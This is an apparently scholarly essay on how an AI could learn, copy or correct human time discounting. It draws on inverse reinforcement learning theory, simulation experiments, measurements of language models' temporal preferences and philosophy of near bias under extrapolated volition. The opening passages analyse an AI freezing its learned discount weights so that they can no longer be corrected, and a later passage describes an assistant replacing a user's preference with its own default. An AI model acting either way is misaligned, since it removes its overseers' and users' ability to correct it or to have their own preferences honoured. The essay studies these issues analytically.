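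Uncertainty about the facts gives the AI little reason not to freeze its weights, since it could still change its plans when it learned something new. Uncertainty about what it ought to value is a better reason. If the AI treats Ana's choices as evidence about her discount and knows that its estimate may be wrong, freezing the weights would keep it from correcting the estimate.

So an AI that simply adopted human discounting might not keep it for long. Ana measures delays from the current day, but the AI would always measure them from the day it froze her weights. Which treatment it favoured would therefore depend on when it became able to rewrite itself. If it froze her weights in 2030, it would still favour the 2065 treatment in 2050, although by then she would want the 2050 one. If it froze them in 2045, it would favour the 2050 treatment.

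The defender wanted the AI to take its discount from humanity and to keep adjusting it as people lived longer or changed in other ways. But an AI that had adopted humanity's weights as its own final goals could have a reason to stop those adjustments.

A hyperbolic discount curve anchored to a fixed date would also make the AI more patient as time passed. A commenter on PhilGoetz's post thought people would choose much the same for society if they could, because they care more about themselves than about later generations but hardly distinguish between people 100 and 101 generations away. The commenter expected them to commit society to favouring the current generation and taking a much longer view afterwards.

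Freezing also brings back a weaker form of Armstrong's time-travel problem, since the freeze date keeps more weight than any later date. With k = 1/19, the freeze date has about 4.5 times the weight of a date 66 years later. Under the exponential discounting in Armstrong's example, the ratio was about a thousand.

Designers could avoid all this by giving the AI the goal of satisfying the preferences Ana has at each time, with a fixed rule for how much each of her selves counts, instead of giving it her discount as its own. The AI would then be consistent even though she is not. But the designers would have to choose the rule, and a similar problem arises with groups, which can reverse their choices even when every member discounts exponentially.

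### PhilGoetz's dilemma

In the thread about the galaxy, PhilGoetz used Strotz's result to argue that an AI that discounts will have a serious flaw whichever way it does so. If it discounts exponentially, it neglects the far future and may eventually let all life die out through some accident that it did not try to prevent. If it discounts in any other way, he thought, its designers have taught it to be irrational. He compared hyperbolic discounting to a contradiction in a system of logic, from which anything follows. The remaining option was not to discount at all, but he expected an AI that did not discount to kill many people for the sake of the future.

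Steve_Rayhawk replied that the proof covers only agents that have to restart their weights from each new present. An agent that could change this about itself might follow a fixed schedule instead. Another commenter objected that the argument has nothing to do with reinforcement learning, which Rayhawk had mentioned. That is correct, since Strotz was writing about consumers, but his proof also assumes that they restart their weights.

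A fixed schedule can give the far future substantial weight. Suppose an AI's weights fall from 1 to 1/2 over its first fifty years and then stay there. The AI is time-consistent, and it gives the year 10,000 half the weight of launch day. After fifty years, it ranks plans as an AI without a discount would. But if the future may be endless, the totals can again be infinite.

Exponential discounting is also less extreme at rates below the 7% that PhilGoetz took from the market, but even a low rate eventually leaves distant benefits with almost no weight. At 0.01% a year, a benefit keeps about 90% of its weight if it is 1,000 years away, but only about 1/22,000 if it is 100,000 years away, which is roughly the time light takes to cross the galaxy.

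His fear of an AI that does not discount the future has some basis, because a large enough future benefit could outweigh any harm to people now. But a limit on what the AI may do to anyone would address this more directly than a discount would, as with Arrow's worry about high savings.

Time-inconsistent preferences are usually called irrational because they can be exploited. Suppose Ana has a booking for the 2050 treatment. In 2030 she pays a small fee to exchange it for the 2065 treatment, and in 2040 she pays another to change back, so she has paid two fees to end up with her original booking. She can be exploited this way only if she is naive. A sophisticated Ana would foresee the second exchange and refuse to pay for the first. Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in disagreeing with one's later self, provided one takes the disagreement into account when planning.

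The harm from time inconsistency also depends on its size, whereas in logic even a small contradiction allows someone to derive anything. Callender imagines someone who discounts by 5% in every period except one, when the rate is 4.99%. A trader could in principle exploit this, but it is hard to imagine one waiting to do so. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose discount weights change only slightly from one time to the next loses little by its original standard.

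Philosophers still disagree about whether rational people must discount exponentially. Spohn's *Indexical utility* (2024) offers a new argument that they should. In a 2018 preprint, *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender made what he considered the best case for that view, then rejected it and concluded that other kinds of discounting are often rational.

Callender's 2023 paper derives the exponential form from two principles of temporal neutrality. The first is that it should not matter whether a date is past, present or future, which gives time consistency. The second is that the calendar date should not matter, which gives time invariance. He does not claim the argument is decisive. People can change their tastes without being irrational, as he did when he came to prefer coffee ice cream to chocolate, and a later self then has no duty to honour the earlier preference.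 Calendar dates also matter, as birthdays do. He prefers to count this as part of the outcome's value, so that champagne on a birthday is a different good from champagne a week later.

Both principles allow the length of a delay to matter, so accepting them is compatible with a discount rate of 5%. Callender considers a stricter principle that would rule out such a rate. Under it, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would have to prefer the red car even if it came in a hundred years and the blue one came today. He suspects that defending a zero rate requires criticising a preference in itself, not just for conflicting with the person's other preferences. Yudkowsky's comparison with racial discrimination is a criticism of that kind.

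## What behaviour can reveal about a person's discount

An AI has to find out a person's discount before it can copy or correct it. Its main evidence is the person's choices, and a choice between an earlier and a later benefit usually has several explanations.

### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose Ana is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year. She may have a pure discount factor of 0.909, since 110 × 0.909 ≈ 100.

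She may instead have no pure discount but believe there is a 9.1% chance that the later payment never arrives. The payment's expected value is then also $100.

Or she may trust the payer and care equally about both years, but expect to be richer next year. If her utility is the logarithm of her consumption c, an extra dollar now adds about 1/c to her utility. If she expects her consumption to grow by 10%, an extra dollar next year adds about 1/(1.1c), again 0.909 times as much.

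Any mixture with the same product fits too:

(pure discount factor) × (probability of delivery) ÷ (1 + growth) = 0.909

For example, Ana could have a 3% pure discount, fear a 3% risk and expect growth of 3.5%.

The explanations matter once an AI can guarantee that benefits will arrive. The table shows what the AI should choose for her in three cases, assuming that any pure discount applies equally to money and pain and that she knows every benefit will arrive.

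| Why Ana is indifferent | $100 now or $105 in a year | The same choice, if her consumption has stopped growing | Relief from 10 hours of pain now or 10.5 hours in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure discount | Now | Now | Now |
| Fear of non-delivery | Later | Later | Later |
| Growing consumption | Now | Later | Later |

An AI that applied Ana's factor of 0.909 everywhere would choose "now" in all nine cells and be wrong in five. Asking her these further questions could distinguish between the explanations, but only if she believes the guarantees and makes no mistakes. A program that learns from everyday behaviour rarely has answers to such controlled questions.

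### Working back from choices to goals

An IRL program needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for calculating what someone with given goals would do. The program uses the model to predict the person's actions under different possible goals, and keeps the goals whose predictions best match what the person did. The behavioural model f turns a reward function R into a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. To learn the person's goals, the program inverts the model by looking for an R such that f(R) = π.

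A common choice for f is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip:

probability of action a in situation s ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β measures how reliably they choose the better action.

Suppose β is 1, and 73% of the time Ana chooses a relief worth 10 units now over another relief next year. Odds of 73 to 27 are about e to 1, so the two values of Q differ by 1, and the later relief is worth 9 units to her today. The program infers that the later relief has a reward of 10 if it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, or 20 if it assumes 0.45.

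The discount is therefore part of the behavioural model, inside Q. Designers normally fix it in advance because changing the rewards can often offset a change in the discount. Skalse and Abate point out that most work on IRL assumes an exponential discount, although research on human behaviour favours a hyperbolic one. An exponential discount makes Q easier to compute, because the value of an action is then its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. Most other discount functions allow no such step-by-step formula.

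### What remains open with unlimited data

Skalse and Abate ask what a program could learn in much better conditions, where it knows the person's discount function and whether the person is naive (ignores future changes of mind) or sophisticated (plans around them). The program has also watched the person long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every situation.

It still can't recover the person's goals completely. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probabilities depend only on how much better one action is than another in the same situation. Adding the same number to the value of every action there changes nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same naive behaviour exactly when

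Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the value as a naive person calculates it, and Φ(s) can be any number that depends on the situation but not on the action. The same holds for sophisticated behaviour, with Q calculated as a sophisticated person would. For every R₁ and every choice of Φ, a matching R₂ exists, and one can construct it by working backwards from the last step.

In the gym example, suppose Ana has the same rewards as before, and another woman, Bea, likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from being fit. Going home is worth 0 to both.

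| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Enjoying the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Bea | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both women are naive and discount hyperbolically with k = 1. As before, Ana values buying the membership at 1, because she plans to exercise, but values exercising at −1 once she has it. Bea's values are the same, although she plans from the start to buy and go home. If β is 1, each woman buys the membership about 73% of the time and, once she has it, exercises about 27% of the time. Nobody could tell the women apart from these choices, however often they repeated them.

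An AI that planned for them without a discount should treat them differently. The full plan gives Ana 13 units, so the AI should help her exercise. The same plan gives Bea 0, while buying the membership and going home gives her 1, so the AI should leave her alone. The AI would face the same uncertainty if it kept their discount but held each woman to the plan that was best for her at the start.

Skalse and Abate show how general the problem is. Suppose a person discounts by d₁ and an AI plans for that person with d₂. If d₁(1) and d₂(1) differ, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. This is true in nearly every environment they consider, since it requires only that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some later situation. If d₁ and d₂ agree after one step but differ at a longer delay that can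 occur, their theorem guarantees only that the problem occurs in some environments. Unless d₁(1) = γ, reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well can also have different best plans under exponential discounting with factor γ.

With k = 1, Ana's d₁(1) is 0.5, so an AI that planned for her with a factor of 0.95 would face this ambiguity almost everywhere. The same would be true if she discounted exponentially with a factor of 0.90. The difficulty arises when an AI replaces one discount with another, as it does when it corrects a person's impatience. An AI that only had to predict Ana's behaviour would not need to distinguish her from Bea.

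"Unlimited data" here means unlimited data from one environment. If an AI could offer to sell both women fitness without exercise, it would soon learn that Ana will buy it and Bea won't. New kinds of choice can therefore reduce the ambiguity, provided the program still has the right behavioural model.

The theorems also cover only episodic environments, in which every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Some of the supporting proofs extend to tasks that are certain to end but have no fixed limit, such as one that stops when a coin lands heads. The proofs can't extend to endless tasks in general, because a hyperbolic discounter's total discounted reward may be infinite. A fixed limit can cover Ana's own life, but it may not cover a plan for a civilisation with no known end.

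### Goals or errors

So far the program has been given Ana's way of planning and has had to infer only what she wants. In reality it has to infer both. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for the process that turns a person's goals into actions, including all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. If p is the planner and R is the reward function that represents the person's goals, the person's behaviour π is given by p(R) = π.

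Even perfect knowledge of a person's policy π does not determine their reward function R. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Whatever an AI does for the person, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and consider three absurd explanations:

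- The person has no goals, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The person cares only about the current moment, and each action they take is rewarding in itself.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at every moment and always picks the worst action.

Given any explanation of Ana's behaviour, a short program can calculate the behaviour and then build an absurd explanation from it. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. A sensible account of Ana is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and their evidence includes how much people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could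 design one in which the sensible account is very short.

The second absurd explanation is that a person discounts the future so heavily that it has no weight at all. No pattern of saving could refute this. If Ana pays into a pension for thirty years, the explanation is that she enjoys making each payment and doesn't care about being old.

The same problem arises with the more realistic question of whether Ana's 5% discount is part of her goals or a bias in her planner. Both accounts predict every choice equally well, and neither is obviously simpler, since each needs the same discount curve. Better data about her behaviour would therefore not settle the question.

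To choose, the program needs a premise about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observation alone can't supply it. For example, if the program assumes that an action is probably an error when the person later regrets it, Ana's regrets about the gym are evidence that her discount is partly a bias. Her statements about herself can help in the same way, but only if the program already assumes that they are a good guide to her goals.

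Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. A program could use them too, but its estimate of a person's discount would then depend partly on which assumptions its designers had given it.

### Experiments that inferred a discount

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's tastes, beliefs, hyperbolic discount and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting) at once. It starts by treating every combination in a given range as equally likely, then gives more weight to those that make the observed actions more probable.

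They tested it on simulated people who walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Each restaurant gives some pleasure on arrival and some a step later. A naive walker sets out for the Vegetarian Cafe, passes the Donut Store and eats there instead. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the Donut Store. In one test, the program was given a record of someone eating at the Donut Store twice and at the cafe once, after a detour. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the cafe. A version that didn't allow for time-inconsistent choices inferred that the person preferred donuts, and could explain the detour only as a random error.

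Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, of whom 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. That is close to the program's 59%, but also to an even split. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's beliefs explained a single trip by a false belief or a taste for one particular shop more often than by temptation. The program's three most likely explanations were the same as theirs.

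Success in these experiments meant agreement with human judges, because nobody can look up a person's true preferences. The program also has a built-in normative assumption that a person prefers the cafe if it gives them more total pleasure before any discount. This treats the discount as something that gets in the way of what people want. Another program could fit the same walks and count the discount as part of their preferences.

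Schultheis and colleagues reversed the problem by assuming that the rewards are known and inferring the discount. Their method uses the moments when someone switches from one action to another. The two actions should be equally valuable then, so the program looks for the discount curve that makes their values as close as possible at all the observed switches.

Schultheis and colleagues simulated two tasks. In one, a person could spend income for an immediate reward or invest it and earn interest at a varying rate. In the other, a person moved along a line between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. The researchers added random errors to the switching times, then searched grids of 121 and 225 pairs of values for the two numbers that define their hyperbolic curve. The best fits lay near the true values in both tasks. They used no human data, and the method works only if the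 reward of each outcome is known exactly. It also finds only the shape of the curve, which could result from either a risk or a pure preference.

A wrong assumption about discounting can be worse than having no data. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including hyperbolic discounting and two kinds of short-sightedness, and measured how well a program could infer their goals from their behaviour. When the program modelled a biased person as rational apart from random slips, its estimate of their goals was often worse than its initial guess, made before seeing any behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person took a poor reward because a better one lay beyond their planning horizon, and the program inferred that the poor reward was nearly as good.

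But when the program knew the bias, some biased people revealed more about their goals than rational ones did. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated drivers who each had one of four sets of goals and had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals were. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally.

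| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability the program gave to the true goals |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the published scores. Guessing among four sets of goals would give 25%, so the most far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing about their goals.

The program usually did much better than the rational model even when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other. This is encouraging for an AI that knows roughly how Ana discounts. But the experiment could measure success only because the researchers had chosen the simulated people's goals. They used simulations partly because an experimenter who misjudged which biases affected real people would also misjudge what those people wanted.

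### Training on comparisons and written principles

Developers of today's language models seldom infer a reward function from how someone lives. A common method is to show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula is the Boltzmann rule applied to the raters' choices, with the score in place of Q.

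The reward model has no separate term for the date of a benefit. If raters prefer an answer that advises Ana to take $100 now, that answer scores higher, whether they were impatient, distrusted the payer or expected her to become richer. Training may use a discount factor, but it usually applies to the successive steps of writing an answer, not to the years in which the advice takes effect. Raters also judge an answer when they read it, long before anyone could see how advice about the next thirty years turned out.

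Developers also train models to follow written principles. A principle could require a model to consider a user's long-term interests, but unless it specifies their weight, the model has to settle the trade-off some other way. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that nobody who delegates decisions to a model can specify their preferences for every case in advance, so the model's default often determines the choice. They measured default attitudes to financial risk in twelve models and found that all were risk averse, to different degrees. Through further training, they could also set one model's attitude to risk quite precisely. They did not test attitudes to time, but the same training could probably set a discount rate if developers knew which one they wanted.

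### How language models discount

Researchers have measured language models' default discounts by giving the models choices like those in human experiments. Early models seemed to discount very steeply. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people do, with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years.

More recent results point the other way. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They fitted hyperbolic curves to the answers and found values of k between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013 a day. A payment six months away keeps about 30% of its weight at the human rate and between about 56% and 77% at the models' rates. The two studies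 used different models, sums and delays, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

Models also differ in how consistently they discount. *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It repeated each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and estimated the interest rate between 0% and 20% that best explained each model's answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its choices fitted a single rate more closely.

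Some models also discount hyperbolically, as people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as the immediate $1,000. If that sum was $2,000, the weight for that delay was 0.5. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. The main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so this trend describes only models with more consistent answers.

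*Utility Engineering* concludes from the hyperbolic shape that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The shape alone doesn't show this, because a hyperbola with a high k is steep too. A curve fitted to delays of up to five years is also weak evidence of how the models discount the next century.

Other tests raise doubts about whether the answers express a preference at all. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models were right at least 95% of the time, and some of the smaller ones among them used a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026),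 several models steered towards sadness did not consistently become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew relative to the delay.

Wording and training can also move a model's apparent discount. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models built for step-by-step reasoning chose later payments when prompted to think about the future, but adapted only partly to who the user was and where they lived. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's preference by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity. At the most effective setting, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer over the short-term one by about 3.4.

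Buchanan and Foster show that the scores a language model computes before it picks a word work exactly like utilities in the Boltzmann rule. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read these scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices, as they must with people. This gives the scores as accurately as unlimited choice data would, but it does not show why a later option has a lower score. A model that chooses $100 now over $110 next year may have learned to be impatient, to distrust promises, or to repeat what people usually say.

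The cause of a person's discounting matters when an assistant chooses for them. Suppose an assistant with a default discount rate of 5% a year has to choose for Ana between $100 now and a guaranteed $106 in a year. It will wait, because $106 is more than the roughly $105 that a 5% rate requires. Ana wanted $110 to wait a year. If she wanted the extra money only because she doubted that the later payment would come, the assistant has chosen well for her, but if she has a pure discount, it has replaced her preference with its own.

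## Whether discounting would survive extrapolation

A designer could defend overriding Ana's discount by arguing that she would give it up herself if she knew more and thought longer. The argument has three premises:

- Much human discounting responds to risk and other circumstances, or rests on mistakes.
- Extrapolation corrects the mistakes and recalculates the weights that depend on circumstances.
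- People who reflected well would disown any pure discount that was left.

The first two premises are fairly safe, but they concern only the part of the discount that isn't pure time preference. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

Even if some pure discount survived, it might be too small to change a particular decision. The table compares 10 hours of relief now with what 40 hours of later relief would count for at different surviving rates.

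| Pure rate that survives | 40 hours in 30 years | 40 hours in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 8.6 | 0.000008 |
| 1.5% a year | 25.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.5% a year | 34.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.1% a year | 38.8 | 29.6 |

If reflection cut Ana's rate from 5% to 0.5%, the AI should buy her the later treatment. It should still choose 10 hours of relief now over 40 hours for someone living three centuries from now, as it would at any rate above about 0.46%. A designer who wants the far future to count therefore needs reflection to remove nearly all of the discount, a much larger reduction than Ana's choice of treatment requires.

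Any answer is a guess. Yudkowsky found guesses about CEV's output so distracting that he asked mailing list members to donate $10 for the right to argue about it for 48 hours.

### What each clause would remove

The "knew more" condition applies to discounts that depend on facts. Callender points to research suggesting that steep discounting may be the best policy for people who face early death, scarce meals and unsafe lodging. The economist Irving Fisher likewise thought that poverty made impatience "partly rational". If such people learned that they would be safe and well fed, their discount rates should fall without any change in their values.

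Some behaviour that looks impulsive may need no correction. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's marshmallow tests, a child could take a small reward at once or get a larger one by waiting for the experimenter to come back, without being told how long that would take. McGuire and Kable argued in 2013 that giving up and taking the small reward is often reasonable under this uncertainty.

"Thought faster" deals with errors of judgement. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates treats the pull of near pleasures as a misperception, like near objects looking larger. Someone who believes that a pain is worse because it is close would correct that belief after more thought. But Ana may know that two pains are equally bad and still prefer to have hers later. More thought about how bad they are won't change her mind, because she has not misjudged them.

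The remaining condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Many people wish they were more patient, but others wish they were less so. Callender mentions South Korea's long working week, which some people blame on a norm against giving up later benefits for present ones. Someone who has postponed happiness for forty years may wish they had cared more about the present.

It is also unclear why a wish about one's desires should always override them. In Callender's example, he finds coffee ice cream more sophisticated than chocolate and would like to be sophisticated, but that doesn't make coffee the flavour he should have. Sometimes people rightly change their ideals to fit what they enjoy. Fred's hatred of Steve is an easier case, because Fred himself believes that acting on it would be morally wrong.

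When Ana says she wishes she were more patient, she may want only her future selves to be patient. Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias*, a 2024 survey of the philosophical arguments, considers someone who cares more about today than tomorrow but equally about all later days. This person has a reason to want to be perfectly patient a year from now, because they would then distribute pleasures the way they prefer today. That reason doesn't apply to being patient now. To find out what Ana wants, an AI would have to learn whether she would also give up comfort today.

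CEV has a further clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which leaves out desires that people don't want their volition to take into account. The AI would check whether Ana wants her impatience to count before working out what it implies. She might not if she is ashamed of it, though the LessWrong commenter who defended basic discounts would presumably want his to count.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to avoid actions that people's future selves would predictably regret. But regret is a poor test of a discount rate, because it reflects only the later self's view. Callender imagines an exponential discounter with a steep rate who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and wakes on Monday to unpaid bills, regretting a weekend that went exactly to plan. By Monday the pleasures are over and the bills are still to come, and people tend to care less about pleasures once they are past.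 The Monday self would object to many things the Saturday self had good reason to do.

### Tyler's prediction and the defender's

Tim Tyler expected CEV to remove pure discounting as people became smarter and wiser, and he thought short-sightedness would be abandoned as cannibalism and slavery had been. He blamed short-sightedness for governments that look no further than the next election. He also compared the AI to a forecasting computer at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and thought it would be idiotic for an ethics graduate to complain that a three-month forecast was too far-sighted for a typical human.

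The weather computer example supports only part of his view. It gives a good reason to build machines that can predict further ahead than people can, but knowing that it will rain in June doesn't determine how much to care about that rain.

The comparison with slavery is more relevant, because CEV is supposed to anticipate moral change of that kind. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to go far enough to find practices that seem normal now but will later horrify people. His suggestions included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Discounting is a plausible candidate when it harms people who have no say in the decision, but a weaker one when Ana neglects her own old age. The comparison is also selective, because it uses an attitude that people have already abandoned. Favouring one's own children is at least as old as accepting slavery, and it has survived centuries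 of moral argument.

The defender expected an AI that built its values by studying humanity to keep humanity's discount rate. He did not want designers to fix it, least of all at zero, because it should change as people live longer, or perhaps move their minds onto computers and run at different speeds. He told Tyler that they disagreed about values, not about what values are. He wanted to preserve human values and thought Tyler wanted to replace them with something less messy. Tyler answered that he personally would lose nothing.

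The defender's inference leaves out the extrapolation. People discount now, but CEV acts on what they would want later and under better conditions. By the same reasoning, an AI that studied Fred would want to kill Steve. The defender added that most people would reject a zero rate if asked, but that is a claim about present opinion. Part of the change he predicted is also instrumental. If people's rates fell just because they lived longer, that part of the rate was never pure time preference, and Tyler would agree that it should change.

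Tyler's confidence has an equally narrow basis. He reported only on himself, and he had already decided that pure discounting was a primitive value.

### Near bias within a life

Philosophers use the term "near bias" for preferring good experiences to come soon and bad ones to come late. Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes someone who chooses one cookie now over two tomorrow, mainly because it comes sooner. The same person would rather have two cookies in eight days than one in seven. Time neutralists think the first choice is irrational on its own. Economists usually object only to the two choices together, because someone who makes both will change their mind. Permissivists see nothing irrational in either.

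Callender, a permissivist, mainly replies to time neutralists that no real person has a preference about time alone. Waiting always involves ageing and having less of one's life left, and these may follow from the laws of our universe. To isolate a preference about time, one has to imagine people who don't associate its passing with ageing and don't know that life is finite. Discounting may be irrational for them, but Callender doubts that this has much to do with us. He warns that purified preferences may belong to an observer so unlike us that we would not accept them as ours. Yudkowsky would call these preferences distant, and an AI would have trouble justifying them to the person it served.

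Greene answers that the case for time neutrality doesn't depend on anyone having pure time preferences. Time neutralists object to nearness as a reason for a preference, whatever the other reasons are. Suppose someone chooses a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it is more likely to cause food poisoning. The first reason doesn't make the second one sensible. Similarly, Ana may prefer earlier relief partly because she is ageing and partly because it is earlier, and Greene criticises only the second reason. Smartt (2022) also argues that Callender gives too little support for rejecting the charge of arbitrariness.

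This reply succeeds against Callender's claim that the charge applies only to imaginary people, but an AI couldn't use it to work out how much of Ana's preference comes from nearness. Greene accepts that psychologists can't yet prove that nearness is a ground for anyone's actual preferences, or measure its influence. CEV might do better, since Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can look inside Fred's mind and see that hatred is driving him.

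Greene thinks the dispute depends on whether we can criticise a preference for its content or only for its inconsistency with other preferences. If only consistency matters, permissivism is right, because changing one's mind over time doesn't mean contradicting oneself at any one moment. If content matters too, near bias seems easy to criticise, because near-biased people choose a life they themselves consider worse, and do so for an arbitrary reason. Greene's one possible exception is someone who lives forever, for whom a very slight near bias might be acceptable because it would stop them from postponing every pleasure endlessly.

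Podgorski is pessimistic about most of the arguments on both sides. He examines the charge of arbitrariness using the example of Garfield, who dislikes pain on Mondays so strongly that he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic on Monday. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to explain why. The best explanation is that the day of the week is an arbitrary reason, but this explanation conflicts with the common philosophical view that people's reasons come from what they happen to want. Podgorski judges the case against near bias to be about as strong as the case against Garfield. Anyone who finds Garfield plainly irrational therefore has some reason to give up near bias, while anyone who thinks that desires need no justification can accept both near bias and Garfield's preference.

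The same argument counts against a preference that hardly anyone wants to lose. Dolores wakes in hospital on a Tuesday and can't remember whether she had a painful two-hour operation on Monday or will have a painful one-hour operation on Wednesday. Most people would hope that the operation was over, although that means more pain in total. If the date of a pain is arbitrary, Dolores should hope for the shorter operation on Wednesday. An extrapolated Ana who dropped her near bias on these grounds would have reason to drop this preference too. She might drop it, or she might decide that an argument with this conclusion must contain a mistake.

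Reflection could also give people a discount they didn't have before. Derek Parfit, Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew have argued that people may reasonably care less about a future self who shares fewer of their memories, beliefs and values. McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them about sixty more good years but would erase all their memories and completely change their character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking the treatment would be rational.

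Podgorski doesn't share this reaction and offers another case. Jekyll has to take a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. He also needs a painful operation, which will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is affecting him. It seems clear that he should choose the single hour. But if a weak psychological connection justified a large discount, he should choose two hours of pain for his altered self. The case is persuasive about pain, since people still want to avoid pain however much else about them changes. A discount based on psychological connection would also not grow steadily with time, because Ana may be more like her present self in two years than in the middle of an illness next month.

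Even a sound argument for neutrality would change Ana's extrapolated preference only if it persuaded her. Under Yudkowsky's clauses, she would have more knowledge, more time to think and the character she wants, but she wouldn't necessarily accept every good argument.

### Whether a patient self lies underneath

The survival argument can sound as if Ana already had an undiscounted preference hidden beneath her impatience. Economists often reason this way about choices that look irrational. They treat such choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error, a procedure called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this procedure assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent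 exists.

One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who had received the mug as a gift and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show which figure, if either, is the students' true valuation.

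Their main thought experiment resembles CEV. Joe, an ordinary man, takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it.

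The example is about display, not delay, but the same question applies to Ana. Suppose SuperAna has all these powers and still feels that earlier relief matters more. Perfect self-control lets her overcome her discount if she judges it to be a weakness, but it doesn't supply that judgement. If she sees nothing wrong with the discount, her self-control gives her no reason to try to overcome it.

SuperReasoner could force himself to have a fixed preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that he might have to invent it, and that it would be Joe's preference only in a very weak sense. SuperAna might likewise settle on a discount rate of zero, 1% or 3% without a decisive reason for any of them. Yudkowsky calls this kind of variation in the possible results of extrapolation "spread", and an AI following CEV is not supposed to guess when there is too much of it.

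The starting point can also affect the result. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The workers knew the snacks and how hungry they usually got, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the difference. An AI that began extrapolating from Ana's preferences when she was hungry might reach a different discount from one that began after she had eaten lunch.

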